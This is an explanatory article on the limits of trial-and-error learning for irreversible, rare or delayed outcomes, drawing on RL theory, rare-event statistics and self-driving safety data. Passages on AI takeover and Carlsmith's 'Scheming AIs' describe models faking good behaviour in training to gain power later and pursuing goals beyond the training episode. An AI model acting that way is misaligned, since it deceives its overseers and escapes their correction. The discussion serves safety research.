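# Why trial-and-error learning cannot directly train behavior on irreversible or never-repeated outcomes

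## What does learning by trial and error need?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a score for what happens, without being shown the right moves. The program becomes more likely to take actions that lead to high scores and less likely to take those that lead to low scores. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board games and video games, and robots that walk and grasp.

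In trial-and-error learning, a score can change behavior only after something has happened, and the change is useful only if the learner gets to act again. Some outcomes never produce a usable score because they destroy the learner, happen only once, or show their effects after scoring has stopped. This problem affects self-driving cars and surgical robots. It also matters in the debate about AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people, because neither the AI systems nor the people trying to stop them would have any earlier takeover to learn from.

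### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives an example with nearly all the parts that trial-and-error learning needs. A mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The program that makes its decisions is the agent, and everything else, including the robot's own motors and battery, is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, which here is just the charge level, high or low. It then chooses an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (if the charge is low) go home and recharge. After acting, it receives a reward, which is always a single number. Each can adds one point, and running out of battery during a search subtracts three.

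The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. This robot's policy would fit on an index card ("search when high, recharge when low"), while in most current systems a neural network does the job. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the last one that counts:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

An episode is one complete trial, from a starting state to step $T$, after which no more reward counts. For the can collector, we treat one working day as an episode. A reset follows each episode. Someone puts the robot back on its base with a full battery, and the next trial begins as if the last had never happened.

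Now some numbers, invented for the purpose. Suppose that searching on a low battery brings in two cans if the battery lasts, and that it lasts half the time. The average immediate reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. Waiting brings in half a can on average, so waiting is better. The agent knows none of this at the start. All it can do is search, note the reward and keep a running average. After one search that average is either +2 or −3, and an agent that happened to get +2 will rate searching above waiting. After a hundred searches the average will typically lie within about a quarter of a point of the true value, which is good enough to choose correctly. (Working algorithms also add an estimate of the rewards that come later, but they need the repetition just as much.)

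The battery dies in about fifty of those hundred searches. The agent can keep learning after each failure because, in the textbook's version, someone always rescues the robot and fully recharges it. If a robot with a dead battery instead stayed where it stopped forever, the procedure would no longer work, because the agent would receive a single −3 and never choose again. Raising the penalty to −3,000 would not help, since the agent would have no later choices for it to affect.

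For an outcome to shape a policy through trial and error, the agent has to reach the outcome, something has to observe it, the score has to arrive before the episode ends, and the changed policy has to be used in further attempts.

A model-free agent learns from scored experience without building a model of how its environment works. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has some prior knowledge or has tried that action "(or a similar action)" and been penalized for it. The qualification about similar actions is important because it means the agent can learn to avoid a catastrophic action without having tried that exact action.

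The need to observe rewards is easy to overlook because the usual mathematics assumes it is met. In a Markov decision process, a formal set-up of states, actions and rewards like the robot's, the agent sees every reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives examples where the agent would see the reward only after pressing a button, or only in areas that have the right instruments. A missing reward is different from a reward of zero, which still gives the agent information. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the agent can never observe its rewards.

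Trial-and-error learning needs repeated attempts, which the field has mostly been able to take for granted. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that typical reinforcement learning runs go through thousands or millions of trials, and that something must return the environment to a starting state for each one. Common set-ups do this every 100 to 1,000 steps, which gives the agent between a few seconds and a few minutes on its own. For a real robot, the paper suggests, a person might reasonably step in every few hours or days, or once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Even when the task is as simple as closing a door, somebody has to reopen the door before the robot can practice again.

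The door example shows that success can end practice as completely as failure. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in a simulated ball-in-cup game, where nothing can break and every move is reversible. One agent practiced without resets. Once it had the ball in the cup, it collected the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch a ball that started hanging below the cup. An agent that also learned to undo its successes, giving itself new attempts, did learn the catch.

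### Four ways for an outcome to go missing

The most obvious way is for the outcome to be irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues mention a car that collides at high speed and a robot that breaks the glasses it is learning to clean. Nothing has to break, though. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022) the example is a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm still works, the object is undamaged, and no sequence of actions will bring it back. A state like this, from which the agent can never again reach good outcomes, is a trap. What the learner lacks there is further attempts. If the outcome destroys the learner outright, it may lack the observation and the score as well. (How far mathematics can protect a learner against traps it has never met is a separate matter, with its own formal results.)

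Whether a mistake is irreversible depends on whether someone can undo it. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a reset as an intervention that restores the system to a particular state, and observes that an agent cannot learn to behave well in states it cannot revisit. If a robot arm pushes an object out of reach, a supervisor can slide it back so that the arm can try again. A robot that breaks a glass can keep practicing only if it has more glasses.

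Whether trial and error is suitable also depends on what has to survive the errors. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers do not care if their Atari agents die millions of times while learning a game. They have no need to care, because the policy survives each death. A wrecked car cannot drive again, but its manufacturer can use the recording of the crash to adjust the policy in every other car it has sold. Being able to learn from the crash does not make it acceptable, however. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use the word "catastrophe" for errors like this, which later driving cannot make up for, however good it is. They complain that nearly all of learning theory assumes such errors do not occur.

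An outcome that never repeats is not necessarily irreversible, and it can be harmless. A best man who gives a speech at his brother's wedding sees the guests' faces and knows within minutes how it went. He has reached the outcome, observed it and scored it, and his later options are no narrower than before. But if his brother never marries again, he won't have a second attempt at that speech in which to use what he learned. Companies and governments often get only one attempt too. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, study how organizations learn when "history is not generous with experience".

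Other outcomes recur often but never enter the score. Suppose a restaurant judges its cook by the tips at the end of each evening. Undercooked chicken tastes fine, so the tips are good, and the customers don't get food poisoning until the next morning. The cook may repeat this mistake weekly for years and get a good score every time. The food poisoning is a beyond-episode outcome, a consequence that arrives after the episode has ended. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training in order to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training actively pushes a model to optimize. He warns that it need not match what anyone would intuitively call an episode. Where it ends depends on how the training process computes its updates, and consequences after that point put no direct pressure on the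 policy.

The restaurant's owner could extend the episode to include food poisoning by calling every table the next day. But some harms, such as lung disease from asbestos exposure, can take thirty years to appear, and an episode long enough to include them would allow only one attempt every thirty years. Lengthening the episode lets the score include delayed outcomes, but leaves fewer attempts to learn from.

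From the learner's side, rare outcomes look similar, but they fail only the first condition, that the agent reach the outcome. Most people, for example, have never had a serious fire at home. A fire would be visible and come soon after the mistake, and enough households have fires for somebody to learn from them. More episodes fix the problem of rarity, though they would not help with a trap or a brother's only wedding. If an outcome occurs once in 100,000 episodes on average, a learner with 1,000 episodes has about a 99% chance of never meeting it, while a learner with a million should expect to meet it ten times.

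Until a rare event happens, the learner cannot tell from its record how rare the event is. A thousand episodes without the event are almost as likely if its chance per episode is one in ten thousand as if it is one in a billion. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves a general version of this. No method can estimate the "missing mass", the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample, to within a given percentage for every possible distribution. The learner therefore needs some assumption about the shape of the distribution that comes from outside the data.

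### No situation comes back exactly

Outside toy examples, no situation repeats exactly, although the discussion so far has assumed that a learner can attempt the same thing again. The can-collecting robot returns to the state "low" repeatedly only because the example's designers decided that only the charge level matters. In a real office, the chairs have moved, the battery is a day older and different people are walking about. "Low" groups together thousands of different situations on the assumption that their differences don't affect the reward.

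Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, base a theory of behavior on the premise that nobody ever faces exactly the same situation twice, so an old lesson can guide a new choice only to the extent that the two situations are similar. They report that in experiments, the tendency to carry a response over from one stimulus to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them, $g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$, where stimuli that seem alike lie close together. If half the tendency remains at a distance of one unit, a quarter remains at two units and about a thousandth at ten. That curve describes living learners, and a neural network need not follow it. But Plaut and colleagues build a comparable assumption into their artificial agent, because it will probably never see the same state twice in the real world. They assume that its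 knowledge transfers between similar states, less reliably the less similar they are.

"Repeated" always means "similar enough for the lesson to transfer", which is a matter of degree. The best man gave only one speech at his brother's wedding, but it may have been his fifth to a room of cheerful relatives, and what he learned from the earlier ones can transfer.

Trial-and-error learning needs chances to correct mistakes in how it transfers from one situation to another. If the robot wrongly treats two kinds of low battery as alike, the next few rewards will expose the mistake and the policy will shift. If a learner wrongly treats a survivable situation as a guide to a fatal one, the first evidence of the error is the fatal outcome itself. All learning may be transfer between situations that differ, and a one-off event may just differ somewhat more, but the limit remains because this correction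 is missing. The transfer may well succeed, but nothing in the training process checks it beforehand.

The limit therefore rules out only direct reinforcement, meaning a change to the policy that comes from observing the outcome and scoring it. This exclusion is exact because the change is calculated from that score. A learner may still act competently when the outcome is at stake. Most drivers, for example, have never been in a head-on collision, but they avoid one quite reliably because they have had instruction and near misses and understand roughly how much damage a car can do at speed.

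Whether an artificial learner can gain competence in a comparable way is an empirical question. According to March and colleagues, organizations that have to learn from rare events try either to experience those events more richly or to simulate the experience. Reinforcement learning has three main candidate methods. Simulation gives the learner an artificial version of the outcome, which it can repeat as often as it needs. A proxy is an observable result that training scores in place of the outcome that matters, such as a near miss in place of a crash. Generalization applies what the policy learned in other, survivable situations to one that was absent from its training.

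## What does training do with an outcome it never sees?

An outcome that never occurs in training cannot change a policy through direct reinforcement, and the arithmetic of the update shows why. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, run a batch of episodes and then estimate how to adjust the policy so that the average reward goes up. In the simplest version, the estimate is

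$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes in the batch, $R_i$ is the total reward in episode $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the state and the agent's action at step $t$ of that episode. The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the policy's adjustable numbers (the weights, if it is a neural network). The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives how steeply the logarithm of that probability rises with each of these numbers. The algorithm adds a small multiple of $\hat g$ to $\theta$, which pushes the policy toward the actions in episodes with positive reward and away from those in episodes with negative reward, in proportion to the reward's size.

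The logarithm corrects for uneven sampling. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, an action that the policy rarely chooses gets more weight when it does occur. With that correction, the estimate is right on average, and an engineer can compute it without knowing the probability of any event in the environment. But facts about the environment enter the sum only through the sampled states and rewards, so an outcome that never occurred in the $N$ episodes does not appear in the sum, however bad it would have been.

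Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode, which is whether to accept a gamble. Declining gives a reward of 0. Accepting always gives a reward of +1, but it also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a 10 million penalty. The average reward for accepting is 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent should decline every time.

Suppose the policy starts out accepting half the time and has a single adjustable number, with $\pi_\theta(\text{accept}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability of accepting is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An episode in which the agent accepts and nothing goes wrong adds +1 × 0.5 to the sum, and an episode in which it declines adds nothing. Over 100,000 episodes in which the agent accepts, the chance of no disaster at all is

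$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

In about nine training runs out of ten, every accepted gamble pushes the policy by +0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to accept. The correct average push is −9 × 0.5 = −4.5. If the penalty for the disaster were 10 trillion instead of 10 million, every number in those nine runs would be the same.

In practice, algorithms usually subtract a baseline from $R_i$, often a second network's prediction of the reward, so that only better-than-expected episodes make their actions more likely. This adds no information about a disaster that never occurred in training, because the second network learns from the same episodes. It might still predict a low reward for accepting if the gamble resembled something that had gone badly before, but it would be generalizing from a different outcome.

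### One disaster in the sample

About one run in ten includes a disaster. The table shows the expected number of disasters and the average recorded reward if the agent accepts the gamble 100,000 or a million times.

| Disasters | Chance in 100,000 | Average reward | Chance in 1 million | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | +1 | 36.8% | +1 |
| 1 | 9.0% | −99 | 36.8% | −9 |
| 2 | 0.5% | −199 | 18.4% | −19 |
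| 3 or more | 0.02% | −299 or worse | 8.0% | −29 or worse |

With 100,000 attempts, the agent cannot record an average near the true −9. It gets +1, which has the wrong sign, or −99, which is eleven times the true loss, or something worse. Even with a million attempts, it sees no disaster more than a third of the time. To estimate the disaster's frequency with a typical error of 10%, it would have to go through about a hundred disasters, which takes about 100 million attempts. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, state that in general, for a fixed percentage accuracy, the number of trials has to grow at least in proportion to one over the event's probability.

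The exaggeration does no harm here, because the agent should decline whether the value is −99 or −9. It would matter if the odds of disaster were one in a billion, because accepting would then be worth +0.99 on average. An agent that hit the disaster early would still stop accepting the gamble, and would then collect no more evidence about it.

A disaster can also be in the sample and still fail to change the policy's direction. An update calculated from a reward of minus 10 million could ruin everything else the network has learned, so engineers often cap the rewards or the size of the update. Suppose the cap turns the disaster into a reward of −1,000. The other 99,999 episodes, at +1 each, easily outweigh it, and the agent again becomes more likely to accept. (A network can also lose the lesson later, while it trains on other things.)

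The gamble is unusually easy to learn from because each episode contains only one action. A drive contains thousands, and the formula multiplies the gradient for each by the same $R_i$. After a single crash, the update therefore discourages everything the car did on that drive, including signalling and stopping at red lights. The effects on harmless habits average out only across many crashes and many safe drives.

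Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, add that crash data alone may not be enough to train a self-driving car. They think training also needs near misses, so that it includes rewards for avoiding a crash as well as penalties for crashing. They also note that much of a drive that ends in a crash may be uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until another driver does something wrong.

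All of this assumes that the agent survives the disaster. If 1,000 agents each accept the gamble 100,000 times unless a disaster destroys them first, about 95 are destroyed. The other 905 have never experienced a disaster, and training has taught them all to accept. Only the 95 had the experience that could have taught the others to decline, and it is useless unless someone recovers it and trains another agent on it, as a car manufacturer can after a crash.

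### The curse of rarity

When rare events do turn up in the data, the ordinary data around them can still drown them out. The published version of the self-driving paper, Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), has a theorem about this. Let $Y$ be the amount by which one piece of data would move one of the policy's adjustable numbers. Call the rare, safety-critical data $B$, with probability $\rho$, and everything else $A$. The theorem compares two estimates made from the same samples. One is the usual average of $Y$. The other replaces $Y$ with zero whenever the sample is ordinary. It makes two assumptions:

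$$E[Y \cdot 1_A] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[Y^2 \cdot 1_B] = \rho \, E[Y^2]$$

where $E$ means the average over all possible data, and $1_A$ equals 1 for ordinary data and 0 otherwise (likewise $1_B$ for rare data). The first assumption is that ordinary data push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so that the pushes cancel out. The second is the independence assumption: the squared size of a push is, on average, the same for rare data as for all the rest. Both estimates then have the same correct average, $\mu$, but their variances differ:

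$$\text{Var}(Y \cdot 1_B) = \rho E[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \rho E[Y^2] - \rho\mu^2 = \rho\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

The usual estimate has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the estimate that leaves out ordinary data, where $\rho$ is the probability of the event. For a one-in-a-million event, that is at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, on which one in a million counts as 6.

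A made-up case shows what this costs. Let each ordinary sample contribute +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the one-in-a-million event always contribute +1. The true average is then one millionth. An engineer who averages everything needs about a trillion samples before the noise shrinks to the size of that signal. Setting the ordinary samples to zero cuts the requirement to about a million. But a million samples is also roughly what it takes to meet the event once, and if the batch contains no rare event, the improved estimate is exactly zero. (Importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent on purpose and then corrects for having done so, is an attempt to get around this in simulation.)

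The theorem depends on two assumptions, and the gamble breaks both. Its ordinary episodes don't cancel out, because each one pushes toward accepting. A disaster also pushes about 10 million times as hard as an ordinary episode, whereas the independence assumption requires the two to be about equal. Nearly all the variance comes from whether a disaster occurs, so leaving out the ordinary episodes would barely reduce it.

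Liu and Feng defend the independence assumption by arguing that networks usually start with random weights, so early in training the size of a push has little to do with whether the data are safety-critical. They add that the assumptions are mainly meant to simplify the theory. Independence seems reasonable for a network learning to recognize pedestrians, where a mistake in a dangerous scene might affect the score much like any other mistake. It seems less plausible where engineers have attached an enormous penalty to a catastrophe, so the million-fold figure shouldn't be read as a general law about rare disasters. A weaker part of the theorem, that leaving out the ordinary data never increases the variance, needs only the first assumption.

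Liu and Feng report that methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception for cars often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance grows as the car becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

### What a clean record proves

People who test a finished policy face the same shortage of disasters as the algorithm that trained it. Suppose a system gets through $N$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

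$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any failure rate above $3/N$ would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of tests of $N$ gambles. After 100,000 gambles without a disaster, the tester can conclude only that the disaster rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the true rate. Accepting breaks even when the rate is one in ten million, so it would take 30 million gambles without a disaster to show that accepting was not a losing policy. The approximation is not accurate for a single success, but the exact formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 95%.

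For self-driving cars, the obvious standard is the human death rate. In the United States that was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. In November 2026, NHTSA put the rate for the first half of the year at 1.02. At a human rate of one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. One death along the way would raise that to about 470 million. Showing that the cars were ten times safer would take 3 billion miles without a death, and some commentators Liu and Feng mention want them to be a hundred times safer.

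Such distances used to seem unachievable. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. That is close to 300 million, but the rule of three applies only if nobody died and all the trials tested the same system. Waymo keeps updating its software, so its miles do not all test the same system.

Waymo's published figures group deaths with serious injuries. On that combined measure, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence about the combined measure, and Waymo could get it from 271 million miles because the human rate for such crashes, 0.21 per million miles, is about twenty times the national death rate. The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. Strengthening it would take far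 more miles, or an argument that serious injuries are a good guide to deaths.

### When the cost comes after the scoring

With enough episodes, an agent that survived its disasters would learn to decline the gamble. Now suppose the 10 million penalty arrives the day after the episode ends. Every accepted gamble then records exactly +1, so the average recorded reward is still +1 after a billion of them, even though about a thousand led to disaster. More data reduces the noise that rare disasters add to the estimate, but it cannot correct for disasters that come after the cut-off, because training estimates only how to increase the reward that arrives before it.

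Training cannot respond to outcomes that come after the end of what Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls the incentivized episode. In his example of a training run from January 1 to July 1, that episode can last at most six months, because no update in the run could have depended on anything that happened more than six months after an action.

The incentivized episode can also be much shorter than the run, and engineers can misjudge where it ends. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, which is the same agent with a slightly updated policy. An agent that always gives will collect 10 points a day from its own earlier gifts, while one that always takes will collect 1. But yesterday's choice has already settled today's gift, so on any single day taking earns one point more. A policy-gradient method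 that scores each day separately therefore trains the agent to take. Carlsmith reports that this happened when Krueger and colleagues ran the test on simple agents in 2020.

Q-learning, another algorithm, sometimes gave a different result. In this simple setting, it keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives also usually starts its day with a gift from the day before, so its average for giving includes points that the earlier choice earned. With certain settings, agents trained this way ended up giving almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm used no reward from later days. Training was favoring an action whose benefit came a day later, after the end of what the engineers would have called the episode.

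Selection among agents can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the developers keep whichever did best in the last game. If losing early games helped an agent win the final one, this procedure would favor agents that lost early games, regardless of the scoring within each game. He calls his understanding of these algorithms hazy and recommends looking closely at each training process and running experiments. In every such case, though, the influence comes through something that happened before the last update, so a consequence that arrives after training ends cannot affect training this way.

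A supervisor who foresees a delayed consequence can immediately give the action a lower score. The policy then learns from the supervisor's forecast, not from the consequence itself, so it will be wrong wherever the forecast is wrong.

A model can still learn goals about what happens after an episode ends, even though training puts no direct pressure on it to do so. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal can earn the same reward in training as the goal of collecting coins within the ten minutes. Training works against the longer-term goal only when pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem will score worse if it spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century.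 But a model that solves the problem in time gets full marks, even if it would also go to great lengths to keep the problem solved next year.

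## Can a learner be guaranteed to avoid fatal mistakes it has never made?

If an agent never took a fatal action in training, its record contains no evidence against that action. A very small example shows that no algorithm can avoid fatal actions in every environment without some outside knowledge, although theorists have looked for proofs that one can.

### Heaven or Hell

An agent faces two doors that look the same. One leads to a room where every later step brings a reward of 1, and the other leads to a room where every later step brings 0. Neither room has an exit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats this as two possible environments, one with the rewarding room, called Heaven, on the left and one with it on the right.

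Theorists usually measure success by regret, which is how much less reward a learner earns than a reference policy, here the best policy for the agent's actual environment. Over $T$ steps, choosing the wrong door gives a regret of $T$. Suppose the agent's algorithm picks the left door with probability $q$. Its expected regret is $qT$ if Hell is on the left and $(1-q)T$ if Hell is on the right, and at least one of these is $T/2$ or more.

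An algorithm counts as learning if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ ("sublinear" regret), because its average loss per step then shrinks toward zero. In at least one of the two environments, this agent's average loss stays at a half or more, however long it runs. The agent finds out which door was which, but only after it has made the one choice that affects its loss.

Adding a safe option does not make a guarantee possible. Suppose the agent knows that one door gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, and that the other door hides either Heaven or Hell. Its regret grows by 0.5 per step if it plays safe when the other door hides Heaven, or if it takes the risk and finds Hell. By the same reasoning as before, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below $T/4$. As Plaut and colleagues describe the dilemma, the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it might lead to paradise, and cannot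 risk it because it might lead to disaster.

An agent that has seen plenty of data can still end up in the same position if what it stores leaves out the part that matters. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this for planners that predict only the average next state. In a made-up example, an agent has 100 steps to reach a goal, and can take either a direct crossing of 20 steps or a detour of 30. The crossing is safe in one environment but traps the agent a quarter of the time in another. The average prediction is the same for both environments, so the planner must act the same way in each. If it takes the detour, it wastes 10 steps where the crossing was safe. If it crosses where the trap exists, it needs 20 steps three times out of four and uses up all 100 otherwise, for an average of 40 steps, 10 more than the detour.

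### How standard theory escapes

Most published guarantees for reinforcement learning rule out problems like Heaven or Hell by assumption, often by assuming that the environment resets after every episode. An agent that walks into Hell in the first of 1,000 episodes can then choose the other door in the remaining 999, so it loses a thousandth of the total possible reward.

Another assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Theorists call such environments "communicating" or, in a closely related sense, "ergodic". An agent that makes a mistake then loses only the time it takes to get back. If the return trip takes 50 steps on average, that loss is negligible over a run of a million steps. Under either assumption, an algorithm can try everything, see what works and make up for its mistakes later.

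A less obvious way around the problem is to change where the reference policy starts. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with what a better policy would do from the states the agent has already reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell does perfectly by this measure, because no policy could do better there.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Suppose an agent takes a random action 1% of the time, and one of the four actions available in some state is fatal. Each visit to that state carries a 0.25% risk of death, so the chance of surviving 1,000 visits is about 8%.

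Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare the assumption that every mistake is recoverable with a more harmless one, that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically, because its designers left out that possibility.

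### An agent that tries everything

Since no algorithm can promise sublinear regret where traps exist, Cohen and colleagues examine a more modest goal, called asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy $\pi$ meets the strong version of it if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1 as } t \to \infty$$

$h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected total reward from that point on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu$ is the highest expected total that any policy could achieve from the same point. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any accuracy.

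A trapped agent meets this standard because the best possible value and the agent's own value are both measured from its actual history. Once the agent is in Hell, both values are 0, so there is no gap between them. Measured from the beginning, the gap would have been 1. Asymptotic optimality therefore requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

Even this is too much to require of an agent that has to survive. The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that the agent's value never approaches 1, meaning that it cannot count on near-maximal rewards forever, though it may still receive the maximum reward any number of times. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or lose access to it. Losing access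 means that the agent eventually has no recurring, recognizable opportunities with even a small fixed chance of causing the event.

The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it keeps passing a red button, which it presses twice and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the third press, after which every reward is 1 forever. Because the agent never presses a third time, it would observe and do the same things in both environments. In the second environment, the best available value is 1 each time the agent passes the button, but No Heaven keeps the agent's own value below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes. This is a contradiction, because the second environment is computable and the agent is supposed to close the gap in every computable environment. The agent must therefore press a third time, and the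 same argument applies to the fourth press and every press after it.

The argument works for any computable sequence of actions of any fixed length, including sequences that might destroy the agent. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. At a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, an agent has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 attempts.

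The only other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A person or an autopilot that had no way to cause its own destruction would have lost much of its ordinary ability. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. They also prove a similar result for a weaker standard, which requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

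The theorem gives no time limit, so the agent might last for centuries. It also depends on requiring the agent to do well in *every* computable environment, including ones where the third press of a button brings paradise for no reason. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. A sensible agent would treat such possibilities as very unlikely and not test them.

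AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable environment by its probability, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. On the first step, a single test of that action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tests the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another test would then lower the expected value to 0.455 or less, so it stops testing. If the rewards were due to begin at step 200, it would never receive them. An agent that stops exploring has no guarantee of finding the best option, but it is likely to live longer in a world where some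 actions are fatal.

### A mentor who avoids the trap

In Heaven or Hell, the agent could solve the problem by asking one question of someone who knows the doors. Kosoy's method generalizes this by letting the agent, at each step, either act itself or delegate the step to an advisor and observe the advisor's action and what happens next. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. It can otherwise choose poorly, and where there are no traps, even an advisor that acts at random would qualify.

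The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, one of which has to be true. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If the advisor would sometimes take the action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it, because an advisor that never enters traps takes only safe actions. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, which leaves a small chance of dropping the true one.

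Kosoy measures time by a horizon, roughly the number of future steps whose rewards carry significant weight. Total regret grows at most as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows at most as the horizon to the power 1/4. If we ignore constant factors, these bounds give an average regret of 0.01 per step and about 100 delegations for a horizon of 100 million steps.

However, the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, at least as fast as that number to the power 3/2. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, which raises a bound of 0.01 to 10. That is useless, because the agent can lose at most 1 per step. Reducing the bound to 0.01 again would take a horizon of about $10^{20}$ steps. Even 100 hypotheses is a small number, since ten independent yes-or-no questions about an environment produce 1,024 combinations.

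*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of environment models, which can be broad enough to include every computable environment. The agent ranks the models by their probability given its history and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its total belief, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst case across these models is best. It lets a mentor choose the action instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

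They prove that if an event has never happened before, the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent gives the true environment at the start. To define $c_E$, imagine a booby-trapped copy of the true environment, identical except that all rewards stop forever once the event $E$ happens. At the start, the agent considers this copy $c_E$ times as probable as the true environment.

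Until the event happens, the copy predicts everything the agent sees exactly as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, so the worst case for causing the event is zero. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor. The proof about the red button also relied on an imagined environment that no evidence could exclude, but that environment was a possible Heaven that forced the agent to press the button, rather than a possible Hell that keeps it from causing the event.

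The amount of pessimism this takes can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, holding the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999999%. (Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the agent would then start with more belief in the true environment.)

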